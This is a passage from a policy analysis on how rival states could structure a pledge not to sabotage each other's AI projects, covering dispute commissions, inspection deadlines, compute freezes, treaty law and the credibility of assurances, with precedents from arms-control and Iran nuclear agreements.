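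A Security Council veto can also shut down an inspection team. In 2015 the Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a joint investigation to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the investigators found the Syrian government, an ally of Russia, responsible for a sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate the next month. An AI inspectorate that needed the Council's approval to continue could be shut down the same way whenever its findings displeased a member with a veto.

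The Council makes more sense as the judge of a breach when the pledge is made to a state that has no veto. If several powers promised not to sabotage a smaller country's AI projects, the Council could in principle find that country in breach. But the country would have to trust five governments, some of which might have made the promise themselves, and it could not block any of them.

### A commission of the two rivals

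The United States and the Soviet Union chose a joint commission for their 1972 arms control agreements. In private meetings of this Standing Consultative Commission, each side could raise suspicions without publicly accusing the other. This worked for minor problems. For example, when Moscow complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from its satellites, the United States agreed to modify the shelters.

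The US-Soviet commission worked much less well for a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide a missile defense. Soviet officials insisted that the radar would track satellites. The commission had no neutral member to break the tie, and the argument continued until 1989, when Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished and easy to watch, but a forbidden training run on 100,000 chips could be over within weeks.

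A state can also stop a joint commission from working by refusing to meet. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a consultative commission, but in November 2022 Russia called off a meeting at short notice. Two months later the United States declared Russia in non-compliance, partly for refusing to meet. Russia suspended its participation soon afterwards. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

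Washington and Beijing could try to turn the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 into a commission. So far the dialogue's only job is to "exchange views," a phrase *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both the White House and the Chinese State Council. Their statements are almost identical, but one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the other "AI." Although this difference is harmless in a press release, the same difference in a treaty might require the commission to decide whether both terms covered the same training run.

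In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published that month, an American expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, each suggest rules for military AI that would address some of these problems. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines to keep AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase to justify different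 practices.

These proposals are rules of conduct and a way to ask questions. As described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they include no inspectors and nobody to rule on a violation, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. The shared definition would still help a commission, which can't apply a limit that its members understand differently. The hotline might help less than it seems. In the same report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on an existing military line after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Chinese members of a joint commission would presumably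 have to wait for instructions too.

### How MIRI's Executive Council would vote

The MIRI draft agreement has the most detailed rules for such a commission. Under Article III, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. Every "proactive" decision needs consensus, and without it nothing changes. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council appoints that body's director-general for four years and may reappoint them once. A director-general who ruled against either country could therefore expect not to be reappointed.

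A country that suspects a violation would first ask the other government for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council can take up the case. It may order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But it must first determine that a violation occurred, which is presumably a proactive decision. In that case, neither the United States nor China could be found in violation against its will. The accused state can also veto challenge inspections and must approve the inspectors.

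Scher and colleagues let both countries run their own verification, so A can still reach its own conclusion if B stops the Council from announcing one. The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to American and Chinese intelligence agencies.

Article XII then allows A to act on that conclusion. A state with "credible evidence" that another is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, without first needing a finding from the Council. Such evidence is easier to find because the definitions treat any unauthorized AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP would count, even if nobody involved had that aim. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action that meets the article's conditions.

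The article does restrain the attacker, which should use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate, explain publicly what it is targeting and stop when the danger has ended. The Council then reviews whether the attack was justified. However, if the United States or China carried it out, the same consensus rule would let the attacker veto a finding that it had attacked an innocent country. The rule also lets B veto an inspection that might have cleared it.

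The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a government from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. They also think that spelling out when force is acceptable may prevent some misuse. That is fair, but for a non-sabotage pledge the result is close to letting A be the judge, even with a committee in place. Under Article XII, a government in Beijing or Washington would know that its safety depended on what the other considered credible.

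Changing the voting rule would not be enough while the Council has only two members. The accused could block any finding that needed both votes, and the accuser could decide alone if one vote were enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the MIRI draft's model for challenge inspections, avoids this problem. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if everyone agrees. To restore the Convention's rule, the Council would need members from other countries.

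### An independent technical body

The IAEA comes closest to an independent judge of whether states are keeping limits on a dangerous technology. Its inspectors collect the facts, but a Board of 35 countries decides whether a state has failed to comply. The Board usually decides by majority vote, with no single government holding a veto, and it can refer the case to the Security Council.

The IAEA applied this system to North Korea in 1993. Inspectors' measurements of the country's plutonium didn't match what it had declared, and in February the IAEA, using American satellite pictures, asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused. On April 1, less than two months after the request, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and sent the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions until 2006.

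The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a political body. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and, years earlier, separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find non-compliance. It had good reasons for leniency, since the quantities were tiny and South Korea had reported the work itself and cooperated afterwards. But South Korea was also a close American ally, and a country with fewer allies on the Board might reasonably doubt that it would get the same treatment.

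In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for AI. This International AI Agency would certify each country's system for regulating the most advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A country refused a certificate would lose computing power rather than protection from attack, so the agency might find it easier to report failures honestly. The threat would work poorly against China, which US-led controls already bar from buying the best chips. A non-sabotage pledge could work better there, because China would still have protection from sabotage to lose.

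Governments can misuse a technical body in several ways, including for espionage. In early 1999, American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and it now had evidence. Intelligence agencies would have even more reason to recruit an AI inspector with access to a rival's data center, since a few files might contain a complete model.

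Governments can also remove an inconvenient official. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get the job back. A quieter method is to leave posts empty. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases.

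*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses past cooperation to assess the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries. The team includes Chinese and Western researchers, which suggests that specialists from both sides can at least work on the problem together. They would probably find it much harder to judge whether one of their own governments had cheated.

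### Separating the finding from the decision

Whether B exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP is a question for engineers, but whether A should end its promise as a result is a political question. The political answer may depend on how large the breach was, whether B has stopped, and what A fears will happen next. Weapons inspectors in Iraq were well placed to answer the technical questions and did so fairly accurately, but the arrangement failed because nobody had settled who would answer the political ones.

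Under the specimen pledge, A's promise lapses automatically if the commission finds a breach that B doesn't end. This keeps A from inventing a breach. But the commission's members would know that their vote could expose B to attack, and B would have a strong reason to threaten or bribe them. They might decline to declare a small violation a breach. If A had to decide for itself whether to end its promise, the members could report what they saw, and A would be responsible for how it responded.

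A five-member commission could decide whether a breach has occurred. Each state would choose one member, and the two states would jointly choose the other three from countries that both trust. Suppose A's member always votes to find a breach and B's never does. A finding that needs three votes would then require the support of two neutral members, and one that needs four would require all three. The next table uses illustrative figures in which each neutral member recognizes a real breach 90% of the time and, when there is no breach, wrongly sees one 10% of the time.

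| Votes needed | Chance of finding a real breach | Chance of a false finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five | 97% | 2.8% |
| Four of five | 73% | 0.1% |

The true difference would be smaller because all three would see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Three votes still seems the better rule, because the requirement for two kinds of evidence already guards against false findings, and a four-vote rule would let B block a finding by pressuring a single neutral member.

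The pledge could then replace the specimen's last two sentences:

> A commission of five will decide whether State B has exceeded a limit or refused an inspection. Each state will choose one member, and the two states will together choose three from other countries before this pledge takes effect. Members serve until replaced. If the states cannot agree on a replacement within 30 days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration will choose one. A finding of breach requires three votes, and the commission will publish its reasons and state how large the breach was. State A's promise continues unless the commission finds a breach and the head of State A's government then publicly declares that the promise has ended. Neither the finding nor the declaration authorizes the use of force.

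The rule on vacancies keeps either state from shutting the commission down the way the United States shut down the trade body. A similar arrangement has kept the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal running since 1981 by letting an outside authority fill a seat if the two governments can't agree. The public declaration matters because sabotage is usually secret. Without a declaration, A could decide privately that its promise had ended, attack, and reveal the decision only if it was caught. The pledge will also need a time limit on A's decision, or A could use an old finding to threaten B for years.

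If the commission can't get three votes to declare a breach, the promise stays in force. This favors B, but less than a veto would, since B can't produce a deadlock by keeping inspectors out. The commission could determine within a day whether B had let them in.

Both governments would dislike showing three foreigners evidence from their spies and laboratories, but the three don't need to see all of it. A could keep its sources secret by using its intelligence to choose which site the inspectors visit and letting the commission judge what they find there. The problem is harder if A's intelligence is alarming, the inspectors find nothing and A doesn't believe them. A might attack anyway, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003. Under this clause, A would be openly breaking its promise and could not claim that the agreement permitted the attack.

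## Setting the steps between a suspected breach and the end of the promise

State A's promise ends only after A has raised its suspicion, State B has answered, inspectors have visited the site, the commission has found a breach, and A's head of government has publicly declared the promise over. If the pledge allows too little time for these steps, A may end its promise over a false alarm, but if it allows too much, B can finish a forbidden training run before the steps are complete.

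One workable order, with illustrative deadlines, is:

| Step | Deadline | What it prevents | What delay costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | As soon as A suspects a breach | A preparing an attack while B thinks it is safe | B has longer to train |
| Explanation | 24 hours after notice | A crisis over a faulty sensor | Little, if inspectors don't wait for it |
| Inspection | 24 hours after notice | A relying on intelligence alone | B can move chips and wipe records |
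| Finding | 10 days after notice | A acting on a suspicion that the evidence doesn't support | A may lose patience and act alone |
| Time to correct | 1 to 30 days after the finding | B losing protection over a mistake it would fix | B keeps whatever it gained |
| Partial suspension | When B misses its deadline | A having to choose between doing nothing and ending the promise | B learns that breaches are cheap |
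| Termination | 7 days after A's declaration, or 1 day in an emergency | A surprise attack minutes after the declaration | A stays bound to a state that is cheating |
| Restoration | After 90 days of confirmed compliance | B deciding that it has nothing left to gain from the limits | B stays exposed longer than necessary |

Inspectors should start work without waiting for the explanation. Chinese officials may need days to get instructions, as Carla Freeman warned about hotline calls, and an American agency might need as long to question a private company.

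### Three existing procedures and their clocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives an accused state 10 days to answer a request for clarification, but the accuser can request a challenge inspection without waiting. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows inspectors to land as little as 12 hours after the accused state receives notice. That state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so they could be inside within five days. They may stay for 84 hours and must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office.

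The two sides can spend much of the 108 hours arguing about where the site's perimeter runs. The accused may also cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and log off its computers. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, but it would at a data center, where they come to inspect the computers.

A procedure also helps only if governments use it. After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on April 7, 2018, a US-led coalition waited a week and then bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. No member of the convention had ever requested a challenge inspection.

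The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers allowed more time. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and reprinted its text, which gave a joint commission 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers then had 15 more, and a three-member advisory board could give an opinion in the same period. The commission then had five days to consider that opinion. After these 35 days, a dissatisfied government could stop keeping its own commitments or notify the Security Council. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a notification unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, a complaint from Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back without anyone else's agreement.

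The full dispute process in the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) was scheduled to take 65 days, but participants could extend the early stages by consensus. The Iran Watch chart *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that Britain, France and Germany began the process on January 14, 2020. Discussions were extended nine days later and became open-ended on February 4. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the deal did not limit the number or length of extensions. The three governments did not notify the Security Council until August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The deal's procedure bound neither country, since Israel had never joined and the United States had left in 2018.

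MIRI's draft agreement is much faster. Article XI gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, compared with 10 days under the chemical convention. Scher and colleagues suspect that even five days may be too long. Inspectors must be admitted within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, but the Council has no deadline for doing so.

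The next table shows how much computation a site could do while each procedure ran, as a multiple of the 10²⁴ ceiling. The calculations use the chip speed assumed earlier and treat the decision by MIRI's Council as instant.

| Procedure | Days | 5,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft, immediate inspection | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, immediate inspection | 5 | 1.1 | 22 |
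| MIRI draft, explanation first | 6 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, explanation first | 15 | 3.2 | 65 |
| Iran deal, until notice to the Security Council | 35 | 7.6 | 151 |
| Iran deal, until sanctions return | 65 | 14 | 281 |

Shorter deadlines can deal with the small cluster, but the large one would cross the ceiling in under six hours, before a foreign inspector could plausibly reach it.

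### Freezing the suspect site

The pledge can require B to stop computing before the two sides settle whether a breach occurred. When A gives notice, B would have six hours to switch off the AI chips at the named site. In that time, 100,000 chips could do about as much additional training as the ceiling allows, and 5,000 chips about a twentieth of that. A could check a large site's heat and power use from a distance. If the run turned out to be permitted, B would lose some time but could resume from the last saved copy of the model, since developers save copies regularly during training.

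A freeze would cause more trouble at a data center that also runs AI models to answer questions for hospitals or banks. Once inspectors arrive, they could let those services restart with the connections between groups of chips slowed to hinder training.

Some buildings can't be frozen. If A suspects that an aluminum smelter hides a data center and B denies it, cutting the power for several hours could let the molten metal harden and ruin the plant. B would have to let inspectors in sooner and watch the exits until they came. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an inspected state to start recording vehicles leaving a suspect site no later than 12 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. But it exempts people leaving the site from searches, and a trained model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket. MIRI's draft allows officials to search people as well as vehicles. Even those searches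 wouldn't help if B had already sent the model out over the internet, so watching the exits mainly keeps the chips in place.

A could also abuse the freeze. By raising one false alarm after another, it could slow B's lawful projects without breaking its promise. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a three-day freeze on 100,000 of them costs about $14 million. Under the chemical convention, the Executive Council reviews whether a state abused its right to an inspection and can consider making it bear some of the cost. An AI pledge could make payment automatic and limit the number of requests:

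> When State A notifies State B and the commission of a suspected breach, it will name the site and describe its evidence. State B will switch off the AI chips there within six hours, and will explain itself and admit inspectors within 24 hours. The freeze ends after 72 hours unless three members of the commission vote to extend it. If the commission finds no breach, State A will pay for the lost computing time. State A may request no more than four freezes a year.

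If B ignored the freeze, power readings would probably reveal it, and the commission could rule within a day. Suppose B then had one more day to comply, and A had to give one day's notice before its promise ended. Including the first six hours, the whole process would take up to 78 hours. In that time, a site with 100,000 chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be a serious overrun, at 14 times the ceiling, but only a seventh of the 10²⁶ operations used earlier as one guess at what a dangerous system might need.

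### What MIRI's Article XII permits

Under the MIRI draft, a complaint does not trigger a freeze. A country that discovers a forbidden run on its own territory must halt and report it. If a rival discovers the run, the faster remedy is Article XII, which lets a government take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the Council.

The article covers more targets than a pledge between two rivals would need. A government may act against a coalition member, a country that never joined or a private group. It may act before the target has started any work, if there is credible evidence that the target "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and use that year to remove or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries may still attack it afterwards if it resumes work on superintelligence.

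The article permits governments to intercept or seize chips, as well as to carry out cyber sabotage and military strikes. They should first try trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But they can skip all of these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations," a description an attacker could apply to almost any large training run.

Several rules limit misuse. The attacker may not annex territory, occupy it permanently or use the operation to overthrow a government. It must include its conditions for stopping in its public statement about the attack, which it can delay for security reasons. The operation must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. A country that thinks it was wrongly attacked can complain under Article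 XI, with the usual 36 hours and five days for a reply. The Council can impose the same penalties as for any other violation unless the attacker can veto the ruling, but the victim has no right to compensation.

A pledge could borrow the public statement and the conditions for stopping. It should leave out the clause on imminent intentions, because B can show inspectors what its chips are doing but not what it plans to do next month.

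### Matching the response to the breach

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder for MAIM that starts with spying and moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes to attacks on many data centers at once or threats to targets unrelated to AI. They want every government to know this order in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

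But the ladder ranks only the attacker's actions. It doesn't indicate which violations would justify which step, so a state that filed a report late can't tell whether it faces a complaint or a cyberattack. MIRI's Article XI doesn't match penalties to particular violations either, so a government that mistreats a whistleblower faces the same list of penalties as one that trains a forbidden model.

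A pledge could match them like this:

| Breach | What B must do | Deadline after the finding | If B misses the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late report, no limit exceeded | Send the report and accept an extra inspection | 30 days | A may suspend cooperation |
| Overrun of up to 10% at a listed site | Lock the model away and give up twice the excess from its next run | 30 days | A may suspend cooperation, and end its promise after 30 more days |
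| Larger overrun at a listed site | The same, and switch off the chips involved for a year | 14 days | A may end its promise |
| Refusing inspectors at a frozen site | Admit them | 14 days | A may end its promise |
| Training above the ceiling at a hidden site | Close the site and surrender its chips, plus as many again from listed sites | 7 days | A may end its promise |
| Ignoring a freeze | Switch off the chips | 1 day | A may end its promise |

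If B used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run, for example, the ceiling for its next run would fall to 8 × 10²³. B should also be able to report and correct its own overrun without risking A's promise. Otherwise a company that discovered a mistake would have a good reason to hide it.

The specimen pledge gave B 30 days to "end" any breach. That is reasonable for a paperwork breach, but in 30 days 100,000 chips could do 130 times the permitted training. B also can't "end" a training run that has already finished. Nor can it prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, whereas inspectors can watch a country burn its chemical weapons. So the requirements in the table cover things inspectors can count, mainly chips and future training.

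If B hides a site, it has to lose more than the site itself. If B only had to surrender the hidden chips, it would end up no worse off than if it had kept them idle. The clause on protected sites allows 30 days to add a missing site to the list. That allowance should therefore apply only where inspectors find no forbidden training.

Partial suspension has a recent precedent. After Russia stopped taking part in New START, the United States stopped sending it routine notifications about nuclear forces, admitting Russian inspectors and sharing missile test data. But Washington kept to the treaty's main limits on weapons, the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps "proportionate, reversible" and lawful. The steps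 were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they did not.

They also left each side knowing less about the other. In a mutual AI pledge, A would do better to start by suspending chip sales or joint research, which would hurt B without making A's data centers harder to check. The promise not to attack should be the last thing A suspends.

### Ending the promise and bringing it back

A shouldn't be able to keep an old finding in reserve and use it as a threat years later. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that knows about a breach can lose its right to invoke that breach by behaving as if the treaty still applied. The convention doesn't specify how long that takes, so the pledge should set a time limit.

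Once A's promise ends, B will probably abandon the limits. Iran warned that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its nuclear commitments, and Resolution 2231 records the warning. B would be unlikely to keep letting inspectors in after losing its protection, even if the text said it was still bound. A therefore has to weigh the breach it has found against the larger projects B might start without the limits.

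Iran had a last chance to avoid that outcome. If the complaining government told the Security Council within the 30 days that it had resolved the issue, the sanctions stayed off. Once they returned, lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. An AI pledge needs an easier way back:

If State B misses the deadline for correcting a breach that allows the promise to end, the head of State A's government has 30 days to declare publicly that the promise will end. It then ends after seven days, or after one day if State B has ignored a freeze, unless the commission first confirms that State B has corrected the breach. If State A does not make the declaration in time, it can no longer rely on the finding of a breach. After the promise ends, State B may suspend its own duties. The promise and those duties resume together once the commission confirms that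 State B has corrected the breach and kept to the limits for 90 days.

The commission would need to meet quickly for these deadlines to work. *Annex 4 Joint Commission* of the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) required a meeting within a week of a request, or within three days if a participant called the matter urgent. Even three days is too slow when B has ignored a freeze, so members of an AI commission should be able to vote remotely.

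### Whether a breach would give A permission to attack

Lawyers could object that A already owes B what it is offering. The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and training too large a model is not an armed attack. Yet a promise not to bomb B "as long as" it respects a ceiling could imply that A may bomb B if B exceeds it. The pledge might also count as an unlawful threat, since the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be.

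The pledge adds to the UN Charter's ban on force partly because it covers more than armed attack. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that breaks nothing counts as force, and international law is quite permissive about stealing files. A promise not to corrupt a training run or copy a model's weights would therefore give B protection that the Charter may not. Restating an existing duty can also add practical detail. India and Pakistan were already barred from bombing each other's reactors when they signed their 1988 agreement, but the agreement let them define the sites and set up a yearly exchange of lists.

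Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state injured by a material breach end or suspend the treaty, but it does not allow that state to use force. Under Article 43, ending a treaty leaves intact any duty that a state has under international law independently of the treaty. If B broke the limits and A ended its promise, the UN Charter would therefore still forbid A to bomb B's data centers.

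Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports a graded response because it lets a state suspend only part of a treaty after a material breach. A hidden training run would count as a material breach, but a late report almost certainly wouldn't. Under Article 65, a state must normally give at least three months' notice before it ends a treaty for breach, except in cases of "special urgency." The convention doesn't define that term, but it lets a treaty set its own rules for responding to a breach, which is a good reason to write the deadlines into the pledge. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The convention wouldn't apply if the two governments issued the pledge as a political declaration instead of a treaty.

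MIRI's Article XII has a weaker legal basis. It cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and claims that this may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a technology that might one day make an attack possible. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with one of the few rules of international law that no agreement can override, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them. A treaty also can't impose duties on a country that hasn't consented to it, so a non-member bombed under Article XII would have no duty under the treaty to refrain from retaliating.

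The convention also voids a treaty that one side obtained by an unlawful threat of force, which is a problem for a pledge that grows out of MAIM. If B signed only because A had threatened to destroy its data centers, B could later claim that it had never been bound. B would find that harder to argue if both states had accepted limits.

The drafter can avoid most of the implied permission by taking the condition out of the promise itself. The pledge would say simply that A will not attack and leave the ways of ending that promise to the later clauses. It could then add:

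> State A makes this promise in addition to its duties under the Charter of the United Nations, which apply whether or not the promise is in force. If the promise ends, State A is released only from duties that this pledge created. Breaking a development limit is not an armed attack, and nothing in this pledge permits either state to threaten or use force.

With this wording, A denies that the pledge licenses an attack but does not assure B that none will follow if the promise ends. The Charter did not protect Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and much of the sabotage B has reason to expect would be covert or digital, where the law is least clear.

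## Making the promise believable to a state that complies

A pledge with clear limits, a fair commission and sensible deadlines can still fail because State B does not believe it. If B expects State A to attack anyway, B might do better to hide its AI projects or rush to finish them.

The American strategist Thomas Schelling described the problem in 1966. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking one more step is also making a promise: "And if you stop I won't." An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling thought this promise was easier to believe when the guard only wanted the intruder to stay put, because the guard had not fired so far. It was harder to believe when the guard wanted the intruder to back up, since the guard might then demand another step back.

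The specimen pledge makes the harder kind of demand. Chinese and American companies have already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state that accepted this ceiling would have to scale back. It would reasonably wonder whether A would then ask for more.

### What research on threats and assurances has found

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, build on Schelling to explain why the United States so often fails to get its way by threatening weaker countries. Power makes a state's threats more believable but weakens its promise to spare a state that complies, because a state that expects to win a war can easily return with new demands. Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, complained to UN weapons inspectors that, whether or not Iraq cooperated, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again." The three political scientists argue that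 a strong state can offset this problem with a record of leaving others alone once they have given in.

They tested the argument in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatens to harass American forces if it refuses. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had made further demands on Vietnam. The researchers also varied which country had the stronger forces in the region.

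China's record of restraint raised participants' confidence in its promise to leave American forces alone after a concession, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also made them about 13% less willing to resist, without making China's threat any less believable. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence in the promise by about a fifth of a point but raised belief in the threat by twice as much, so on balance participants became more willing to give in.

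These effects are modest, and a member of the public reading a story is in a very different position from a government deciding whether to hold back its AI program. Still, the effects suggest that A can build a record of restraint without making its threats look empty.

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Pauly (2025) is more pessimistic about combining a threat with a promise. Pauly uses "assurance dilemma" for situations in which a government's efforts to strengthen its threat weaken its promise. If A moved bombers within range of B's data centers, for instance, B would take the threat more seriously but might also conclude that A had already decided to attack.

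Pauly gives three reasons why B may still expect punishment if it complies. A might punish B over another quarrel. Another country might attack even if A was satisfied. And by complying, B might reveal something that led to new threats. A can reduce these fears by separating its demands, so that B gains something from meeting one of them, and by showing that it can restrain other potential attackers. A can also tell B what A already knows, so that B gives away less by admitting it.

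His evidence comes from archives and interviews about the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He finds that breakthroughs tended to come when the promise became more believable, not when the threat did. But states have threatened sanctions or force over nuclear programs at least 21 times, so four cases can't show how often this happens. Other things also changed during these cases. Iran, for example, elected a more conciliatory president two years before its 2015 nuclear deal. Pauly does not claim that assurance is enough by itself. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), he says it took severe sanctions and military threats to get Iran to negotiate seriously.

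### Iran while it kept the limits

Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons typically use, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran sent most of its existing stock abroad. In return, the United States and other powers lifted sanctions related to its nuclear program. None of them promised not to attack Iran, although an annex offered training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites from sabotage.

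From January 2016, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran twice exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a material used in certain reactors, by less than 1%, and shipped the excess abroad each time.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and began to reimpose sanctions. He argued that its main limits would expire too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He also pointed to documents that Israel had taken from a Tehran warehouse, which showed that Iran had lied about earlier weapons work. His administration expected more pressure to produce a better deal. Iran replied that it had kept its promises, that the inspectors had confirmed this, and that the United States had punished it anyway. It stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to preserve the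 trade Iran had gained.

### Iran after it exceeded the limits

In mid-2019 Iran began exceeding the limits in announced steps, which it said it would reverse if it got the economic benefits back. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had restricted inspections. By May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for about nine weapons if enriched further.

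Iranian officials sometimes spoke of this capability as a protection. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), the capability seems at first to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iranian-backed groups. But as Iran's other forces weakened during 2024, its leaders concluded that drawing attention to the program could bring on an attack. B might face the same problem if it kept a large stock of idle chips as insurance against A breaking its promise.

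On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel said Iran was close to a bomb. Iran denied wanting one, and Pauly says there is no public evidence that it had restarted the weapons program it halted in 2003.

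War interrupted negotiations again in 2026. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that on February 26 the Omani mediator announced "significant progress" and planned technical talks for the following week. Trump still wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether, and Iran insisted on continuing. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Pauly thought the attack looked like an attempt to replace the government.

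| Period | What Iran did | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Kept the limits, apart from two small overruns | Gained sanctions relief |
| May 2018 to mid-2019 | Kept the limits | Lost much of that relief when the United States withdrew |
| Mid-2019 to June 2025 | Exceeded the limits further and further | Faced more sanctions, suspected Israeli sabotage and, in 2024, Israeli air strikes on air defenses and missile factories |
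| June 2025 | Was negotiating, but far above the limits | Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites |
| February 2026 | Was negotiating, and insisted on enriching | The United States and Israel attacked its government as well as its military |

Iran lost its economic reward while it was complying, but no rival openly bombed it until after it had begun to exceed the limits. Israel's air strikes in 2024 were a response to Iranian missile attacks, and the enrichment plants were not bombed until June 2025, about six years after Iran first exceeded the uranium limits. The Stuxnet virus sabotaged the Natanz enrichment plant before the deal, and explosions that Iran blamed on Israel damaged the plant in 2020 and 2021. No comparable sabotage is publicly known from the period when Iran kept to the limits, though a successful covert operation might have stayed secret.

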